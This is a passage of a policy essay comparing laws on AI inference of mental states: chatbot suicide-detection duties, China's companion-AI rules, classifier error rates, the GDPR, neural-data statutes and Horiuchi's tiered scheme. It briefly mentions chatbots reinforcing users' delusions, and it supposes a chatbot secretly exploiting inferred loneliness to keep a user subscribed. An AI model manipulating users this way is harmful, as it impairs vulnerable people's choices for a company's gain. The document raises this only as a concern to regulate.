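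New York's new law can prevent a chatbot from following up on distress that the old law requires it to respond to. Suppose a 15-year-old writes on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks for help giving away his games console. A friend would connect the two. On Monday the chatbot must refer him to a crisis line, because the new law leaves the old duty in place. But on Tuesday the new law bars it from using Monday's message, and asking whether he is all right could count as an unprompted question about his emotions. California's Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's memory for children by default, but avoids this problem by exempting information needed for their safety.

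### China

Five Chinese government bodies issued measures on human-like interactive services on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users.

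Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency, reported that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. A more specific draft, which the government published for comment in December 2025, would have required companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were, and to intervene if they found extreme emotion or addiction. If a user clearly stated a plan for suicide, a person would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

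The measures are based on several statutes, including the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover for serious mishandling of personal data. A company that monitors its users' emotions could easily mishandle their data.

Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes emotional dependence as the risk the rule targets, regardless of what the chatbot says. On the day the rule took effect, China's two largest AI platforms shut down the customised characters that millions of users had formed relationships with. The platforms therefore no longer need to detect which users are dependent on the characters, but users who weren't dependent lost them too.

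*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the measures for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and proposes adding users' mental condition. This could protect a lonely 40-year-old whom age-based rules miss, but companies would have to infer more about every user to find that person.

Companies can measure time spent with a chatbot, which is one sign of dependence, without inferring anything about a person's mind. Adam's Law limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, so nobody has to decide which children are dependent.

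### How companies find distress

A company can meet these duties by running a classifier, a model that scores each message or conversation for signs of danger. If the score passes a threshold, the system can show a crisis line, pass the conversation to a model that handles such subjects more safely, or send it to a human reviewer. The company can also train the chatbot to notice these signs and respond. Keyword matching alone works poorly because it can flag "this homework makes me want to die", which usually isn't a warning, and miss "I won't be a burden after Friday", which may be one.

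A system with a lower threshold for flagging distress identifies more people in danger but also wrongly flags more people who aren't. A sensible system would use a higher threshold for messaging someone's parents than for showing a crisis line, because an unnecessary message to parents can do a lot of harm, while showing a crisis line unnecessarily does little.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one such system. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, had outside clinicians review them, and used them to train and test its models. It also moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. In October 2025 it published initial estimates of how common these signs were:

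| Possible signs of | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs, while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

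These figures estimate what people typed, not how many were ill. OpenAI warned that the numbers could change materially as its methods improved, and that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for something this rare. The announcement gives no error rates for the detection. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.15% of users would produce the suicide figure even if no user were suicidal.

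OpenAI also reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave a satisfactory reply in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. These figures don't measure how many people in danger the system misses. The clinicians who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### How many flags would be wrong

If OpenAI's 0.15% figure is exactly right, 1,500 of every million users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. With illustrative error rates, a classifier might catch 90% of those people and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else.

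The classifier finds 1,350 of the 1,500 and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, or 9,985 people, so about 88% of its 11,335 flags are false. In general, the proportion of flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of users in the state, *r* is the share of them that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags.

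| Classifier | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 88% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,350 | 150 | 999 | 43% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.02% | 900 | 600 | 200 | 18% |

The results in the middle row would require a much better classifier. Raising that classifier's threshold might give a company the results in the last row, with far fewer false alarms but four times as many people missed. For psychosis and mania, at 0.07% of users, the first row's classifier would be wrong about 94% of the people it flagged.

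Human reviewers could remove many false flags, but they would have to read the conversations. With 800 million users, the first classifier would send them the chats of about nine million people a week, most of whom would be in no danger.

### Which GDPR exception could support detection?

The Commission interprets the AI Act's emotion rules as not covering a classifier that analyses only typed words. But a flag such as "suicidal" or "possible psychosis" is health data under the GDPR, even if it is false. An American law can't serve as the basis for the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest.

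The conflict between New York's law and the GDPR matters most for a company based in the EU that has users in New York. New York requires the company to detect suicidal messages. The GDPR applies to the company's processing wherever its users are, and allows that detection only under an exception that New York's legislature can't create. An American company can more easily run different systems for users in different places.

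Explicit consent is the most practical exception. A company could ask people when they sign up whether it may look for signs of crisis, but anyone who refused would go unprotected. If the company turned away everyone who refused, consent might not be freely given, as with Grindr. The company could at least argue that detection protects the user.

The exception for protecting someone's life covers only people who are incapable of consenting. It rarely applies here, because most people who can type a message can also answer a request for consent. Someone in acute psychosis may be unable to consent, but the company would have to scan everyone's messages to find that person. The exception is more likely to apply when someone has described an overdose and stopped replying, and the company wants to send an ambulance.

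A therapy app run by clinicians might use the healthcare exception, which requires professional secrecy, but an ordinary chatbot company can't easily claim to be treating its users.

The EU could settle the matter by passing a law that requires or permits detection and limits what companies do with the results. The Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being. That general duty is a weak basis for scanning private chats, because the public-interest exception also requires specific safeguards.

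Facebook faced this problem long before chatbots. When it expanded its software for finding suicidal posts in 2017, it left out the EU. Instagram began using similar software there in 2020, but only to hide or remove posts. It did not send them to human reviewers while its parent company discussed the matter with Ireland's regulator.

Brazil's LGPD is more permissive. It allows companies to process sensitive data without consent when that is indispensable to protect someone's life or physical safety, even if the person is able to consent. A company would still have to show that scanning every conversation was indispensable.

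### If the woman had spoken

Analysing the woman's voice would add duties under the AI Act, and the service would still need a GDPR exception. Classifying a transcript of her speech would probably not change the service's duties, but a system meant to infer despair from her trembling voice would be an emotion recognition system, subject to the notice duty now and the high-risk duties later.

The Act's definition covers intentions as well as emotions, and planning suicide is an intention. A provider might still argue that it detects illness instead, but the Commission's draft also treats sorting people by their health from a bodily feature as high-risk.

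The EU would usually ban a workplace voice system that looked for burnout or despair. New York's detection duty excludes chatbots that a business uses only internally, and Adam's Law excludes those that employers offer only to their staff. So neither law requires detection in internal workplace chatbots, where the EU is most likely to forbid it.

### Safety and privacy

The case for detection is that people already tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, sometimes before they tell anyone else, and the chatbot will answer whether or not it recognises the danger. If it doesn't, it may give harmful advice or agree with a delusion. A company can hardly require its model to respond carefully to suicidal users while forbidding it to detect them. In its analysis of another chatbot bill, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes companion chatbots that reinforce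 vulnerable users' false beliefs, and a wave of lawsuits from families who blame chatbots for deaths. The claims in those lawsuits are allegations, not findings.

Privacy objections are strongest against what happens after detection. A teenager who fears that a chatbot will alert his parents may stop confiding in it, and may have nobody else to tell. If he is in despair because he is gay, the alert could lead his parents to find that out. Adam's Law reduces this risk by barring notifications that threaten serious harm to the child, but the company has to judge that threat from the child's account alone. A stored record that a user was flagged could also leak or reach an insurer. A company that can tell which users are becoming dependent on its chatbot could use the same classifier to keep them talking.

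These objections are much weaker against a system that responds to what someone has just written, shows a crisis line and stores no label. California's annual reports require only a count of referrals, not a record of who was suicidal. But a system that looks only at the latest message would still miss the boy with the games console, because his second message looks harmless without the first. It would be reasonable to keep Monday's message for a few days, for safety purposes only, to detect cases like his, but New York's new law makes no exception for this.

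## Other places to draw the line: brain data, any source, or use

The American laws on suicidal users apply to typed messages, while the EU's emotion rules, as the Commission reads them, apply only to biometric data. Lawmakers and scholars have tried other ways to decide which inferences about the mind to regulate. Some approaches protect brain data, some cover an inference regardless of the data it came from, and some would regulate only how people use it.

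### Data from the brain

If the employer in the hiring case asked applicants to wear a headband that measures the brain's electrical activity, and software derived the "emotionally unstable" score from the readings, those readings would be "neural data" in California. The state's consumer privacy law has treated such data as sensitive since January 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024) describes the definition as covering information generated by measuring activity in the central or peripheral nervous system, except information inferred from "nonneural information". The committee considered this exclusion necessary because all human behaviour comes from the nervous system, so almost any measurement of a person could otherwise be sensitive.

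The committee gives pupil dilation, breathing rate and motor activity as examples of non-neural information. Speaking is motor activity, so the definition seems to exclude the recording of the phone interview as well as the transcript.

California's privacy law still gives some protection to an applicant scored from a recording or transcript. It treats a profile of someone's psychological trends or attitudes as personal information, and information that a company analyses about someone's health as sensitive. If the data also counts as neural data, the person can tell a business to use it only as far as its service requires. *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) points out that this right applies only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about someone, as the employer with the headband would.

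Colorado's legislature gave fuller reasons for singling out the brain. Its *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) states that collecting neural data always involves involuntary disclosure, because people can't choose which neural information to reveal. A device may also collect information they didn't know about themselves. But the law protects neural data as "biological data", which it defines as data used or intended for identification. Victory doubts that this covers many consumer products, because companies don't currently identify people by their neural data. The law might therefore not cover a headband that sends a games company data on when its players are excited, although lawmakers had such headbands in mind when they wrote it. A court could read the law more widely, because the law also says that biological data "includes neural data" and defines neural data without mentioning identification.

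The nervous system is also difficult to separate from the rest of the body. Under a broad definition, computer mouse movements could count as neural data, because nerves carry the signal to the hand. Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system, although its activity is closely linked to activity in other nerves. Montana's law excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation. Perhaps by accident, Montana also put its rule into a genetic privacy law whose duties apply only to genetic-testing companies and others that handle genetic data.

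A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution directs lawmakers to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Horiuchi describes the amendment as a direction for future legislation rather than a working set of rules. The amendment doesn't set general rules for inferences from text.

Some bills that American states considered in early 2026 would count information derived from behaviour as neural data, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). That would protect people whose employers score their emails, but only by classifying information from those emails as neural data.

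### Any data that allow the inference

UNESCO took a broader approach in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that can form the basis of national policies. In Horiuchi's account, paragraph 17 applies the same ethical principles to neural data and to other data that can be used to infer mental states. Paragraph 85 asks countries to consider treating all such data as sensitive, and paragraph 83 recommends rules that vary with the risk.

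A brochure by UNESCO's national commissions in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples of data that can reveal a mental state without neurotechnology. All three come from the body, but the phrase "non-neural data" could also cover a diary, a job interview and almost anything else. A country that followed paragraph 85 literally would have the same problem as the EU after *OT*. It would have to treat grocery orders and playlists as sensitive data because someone could guess a mood from them. Paragraph 83 lets countries avoid this by applying the same principles to everything and keeping the heavier duties for risky uses.

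Paragraph 86 calls for explicit opt-in consent or another legal basis before anyone collects or shares the data, except in life-threatening emergencies. At work, the Recommendation would stop employers from using such data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to. This is wider than the AI Act's workplace ban, which is limited to biometric data, but weaker because workers can consent. The Recommendation says workers' consent to neurotechnology should be freely given, which may be hard for an employer to prove.

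California now has a binding workplace rule of this broader kind. Santiago (2026) explains in *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* that Assembly Bill 1883 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data or to recognise, infer or predict employees' emotional states. Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban on emotion prediction along with other AI laws for workers. The law would take effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's usual timetable.

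The law's definition of a surveillance tool includes systems that collect employees' communications, so software that scans staff messages for anger appears to be illegal in California. The Commission considers such software outside the EU ban. HR Dive reports that the bill's definition of neural data repeats the exclusion for non-neural information, but that exclusion doesn't limit the separate ban on inferring emotions. Penalties are up to $500 per violation, far less than the EU's, although courts can add punitive damages. It is less clear whether the law protects job applicants.

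The word "emotional" will cause arguments in California too. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes a worker who answers patients' calls for the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. Her hoarse voice has caused her trouble with software that scores her empathy. Her employer could argue that the software rates how a call sounds, not how she feels.

### Horiuchi's three conditions and seven questions

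Horiuchi's article, from August 2026, proposes a detailed scheme that would work for any kind of data. It applies when a practice meets three conditions:

1. Technology produces or materially shapes a representation, such as a score, label, profile or alert, or someone has set it up to do so.
2. Someone presents or treats the result as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, attends, remembers, intends, decides, controls their actions or is psychologically disposed.
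3. The result is linked, or reasonably linkable, to an identifiable person.

A vendor can't avoid the second condition by calling the result "engagement" or "risk". The scheme does not cover ordinary next-word prediction, recommendations based only on what people chose or did, research totals that nobody uses to act on individuals, or judgments that people make without technology. It also does not cover a heart-rate reading unless software uses it to make a claim about anxiety.

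Whoever controls the practice then works through seven questions. The first is whether it meets the three conditions.

| Question | Effect of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the practice meet the three conditions? | The scheme applies |
| 2. Does a system act on an inferred state, without consent or an independent human decision, in a way that could override or redirect the person's body, treatment, communication or important choices? | Presumptive ban |
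| 3. Is the inference, or the way someone obtains or uses it, hidden from the person? | Can contribute to a ban |
| 4. Does it feed into a major decision, such as one about a job, insurance or policing? | Tier 3; can contribute to a ban |
| 5. Would refusing cause the person substantial disadvantage, with no equivalent alternative? | Tier 3; can contribute to a ban |
| 6. Does the practice involve invasive or closely embodied technology, continuous monitoring, exposure of a core attribute to others, or a vulnerable person? | At least Tier 2 |
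| 7. Could an intervention foreseeably go wrong in a serious way that is hard to reverse? | At least Tier 3 |

An implant that changed its stimulation whenever it detected low mood, without the patient's consent, would fall under question 2. The other route to a ban requires a combination of answers:

(3 or 5) *and* a core attribute *and* (4 or personalised manipulation)

"Core attributes" include mental health, religious or political commitment, intentions, and personality judgments that are highly sensitive or reveal a vulnerability. "Personalised manipulation" means exploiting an inferred weakness to impair someone's reflective choice. The bans are presumptive because an organisation can seek an exception, but it must prove, among other things, that the practice is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that nothing less restrictive would work.

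Practices that escape a ban fall into one of three tiers, each of which keeps the duties of the tier below:

- **Tier 1** covers uses such as a private mood diary on someone's own phone. The provider must explain what the system claims to measure and how uncertain it is, allow deletion, and not pass the results on by default.
- **Tier 2** adds tests of whether the system measures what it claims to, including for different groups of people. It also requires explicit, renewable permission and a way to pause the system or correct its results.
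- **Tier 3** requires evidence that the system works for its actual use, independent review, and a way to challenge the result. An employer or other gatekeeper must also provide a human reviewer who can depart from the result and, where feasible, an equivalent route without the inference.

Each party's responsibility depends on what it controls, and a contract can't remove its duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must document the model's conditions and limits and support feasible safeguards, but doesn't have to validate every use that customers find for it. The provider's duties grow if it designs or markets the model for inferring mental states, knows of a specific foreseeable deployment, or controls an important safeguard. A company that builds an application on the model has to define what its score means and record how it obtained the score. The deployer, such as an employer,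 has to test the score on its own applicants and take responsibility for how it uses the score.

This is similar to the most sensible reading of the AI Act, which is to judge providers by what they offer and employers by what they do. But the scheme is a proposal that nobody has tested in practice. Horiuchi calls its thresholds provisional and accepts that evidence might favour two tiers or four.

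### A hiring score and a chatbot reply

Horiuchi puts the "emotionally unstable" score in Tier 3 whether it comes from a brain signal or from text, because an employer uses it to decide who gets a job. The employer would have to show that the score works for that purpose. Many employers would have trouble showing this, given how poorly chatbots have scored personality from interview transcripts.

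That classification applies if the answer is "yes" only to questions 1 and 4. If the employer doesn't tell applicants about the software, the answer to question 3 is also yes. If it does tell them, but refusing means losing any chance of the job, the answer to question 5 is yes. In either case, the score would be banned if "emotionally unstable" is a core attribute, which it plausibly is, as a judgment about mental health or a vulnerable personality. The employer could stay in Tier 3 by disclosing the software and giving applicants who refuse it an equal chance.

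The label "about to quit" is simpler, because Horiuchi counts intentions as core attributes. An employer who secretly inferred it and used it to deny a promotion would face a presumptive ban, whether or not an intention counts as an emotion. "Probably gay" fits the scheme less well. Sexual orientation concerns what people feel, but Horiuchi doesn't name it among the core attributes and excludes demographic and preference variables that merely correlate with a mental characteristic. The AI Act and the GDPR both name sexual orientation, so the scheme would be a poor replacement for them there.

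An ordinary chatbot reply usually falls outside the scheme at question 1. A chatbot that corrects a paragraph predicts words but makes no claim about the writer's mind. If its reply begins "I can see you're frustrated", it arguably does make such a claim, and the user's account links that claim to a person. The reply would then be in Tier 1, unless the user was a child or otherwise vulnerable, and the company would have to explain the system's limits. That requirement seems disproportionate for a polite phrase, though a general notice might cover every such reply.

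The result changes if the chatbot secretly infers that a user is lonely and uses this to impair their judgment about cancelling a subscription. The scheme presumptively bans this practice because the inference is hidden, it reveals a vulnerability and the company uses it to manipulate the user, even though the user provided only typed text.

Looking for suicidal users would still be difficult under the scheme. A classifier that does this would be in at least Tier 2, since it concerns vulnerable people, and Tier 2 requires explicit permission unless there is a specific legal basis for proceeding without it. Companies in the EU already have much the same problem under the GDPR.

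### Should the law recognise "mental data"?

Scholars disagree about whether to protect a general category that includes ordinary data. According to Horiuchi, Brown distinguishes natural, digital and neurotechnological mind reading, and rejects limiting protection to neurotechnology. Bertoni and Ienca discuss a functional category that covers mental information obtained by neural or non-neural means. Their 2024 paper was written for the committee that oversees Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, but it doesn't state the Council's official position.

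Han and Chen give a reason to doubt that data can contain a mental state. They argue that what a brain-computer interface appears to read depends partly on the task, on how researchers calibrated the device to that person, and on whether the person cooperates or resists. Horiuchi adopts much of this criticism, so the scheme regulates claims about a mind instead of "mental data" and requires records of how a system obtained each result.

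Naming such claims in law could still give weak science official standing. Horiuchi replies that covering a claim does not make it valid or admissible, and that coverage "imposes a duty to justify or exclude". This answers the objection in principle, but the scheme sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor whose scores correlate weakly with a questionnaire could pass a lenient review and then advertise the approval. A ban avoids this risk, which is one advantage of California's new workplace law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the practices in an earlier version of that bill "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".

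Laws that cover only brain data carry a similar risk. Victory warns that they exaggerate what the devices can do and encourage "neuroessentialism", the idea that neural data are unlike all other sensitive data. Heart rate, breathing and speech can reveal at least as much about an emotion as brain data.

### Is the brain special?

The case for special rules for brain data is that people can't control what a brain sensor picks up the way they can control their words. In testimony to Vermont's legislature, *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, Collins (2026) calls the existing state laws critical steps to protect people who buy neurotechnology. Implants also raise concerns that transcripts don't, because they can act on the brain as well as record it.

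But words are less voluntary than this suggests. An applicant chooses what to say in an interview, but doesn't choose to disclose the personality traits that a model infers from it. Brain decoding has also required far more cooperation than analyzing a transcript, which an employer can paste into a chatbot in seconds. In one experiment that California's committee describes, University of Texas researchers recorded a person's brain activity during 16 hours of spoken stories before their decoder could produce text from it. The decoder could then often describe events in silent films the person was watching.

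According to Horiuchi, López-Silva and colleagues take a middle position. They think neurotechnology may create distinctive risks to mental privacy, but that this doesn't settle whether a new right is needed. Horiuchi would apply the same conditions to brain data and text, then add duties for features that make a device more dangerous. For example, an invasive sensor would bring duties on bodily safety and removal, and a device that adjusts itself to the brain would need an emergency stop. This is better than a rule limited to neural data, because it also protects an applicant whose personality is scored from a transcript, without applying the extra duties for brain devices to that scoring.

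### Existing law and rules on use alone

Some of this may already be law. Horiuchi cites work by Rainey and colleagues showing that the GDPR's principles can deal with many concerns about neurotechnology, and accepts that nobody should have to meet the same duty twice. The remaining gaps are narrower. Article 22, for example, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if based solely on automated processing, so an employer may avoid it by having a manager make the final choice. Official guidance says a token review isn't enough, but an applicant would struggle to prove that the manager merely approved the score. Tier 3 would require a meaningful review either way.

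A more radical alternative is to stop classifying inferences and regulate only harmful acts. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) asks whether regulation should target neural data, the technology, its developers and users, or the harms. Victory urges lawmakers to be clear about which uses and outcomes concern them. California took this approach in SB 947, another 2026 bill on automated decisions. It prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The rule applies whether the system infers an emotion, counts late arrivals or reads a brain signal.

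Rules on use avoid most of the arguments about what an emotion is or whether a voice is biometric data. They also work when a system infers something and acts on it at once, leaving no label to regulate. Horiuchi considers these rules the most serious alternative and agrees that they should prevail wherever lawmakers can define the harmful act directly.

Horiuchi replies that some duties have to apply earlier. Suppose a recruitment agency stores the "emotionally unstable" label and sends it to ten employers. A rule on hiring decisions applies to each employer separately, and an employer who never mentions the label is hard to catch. If the agency had to tell the applicant about the label, record how it was produced and limit who received it, the applicant could challenge it before the first rejection.

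The GDPR already imposes some of those earlier duties in the EU, such as letting people see and correct their personal data, so the case for Horiuchi's scheme is stronger where privacy laws are weaker. In the EU, a narrower rule would address much of the problem in the hiring case by requiring employers to prove that any psychological score works before using it on applicants, whatever data the score came from.
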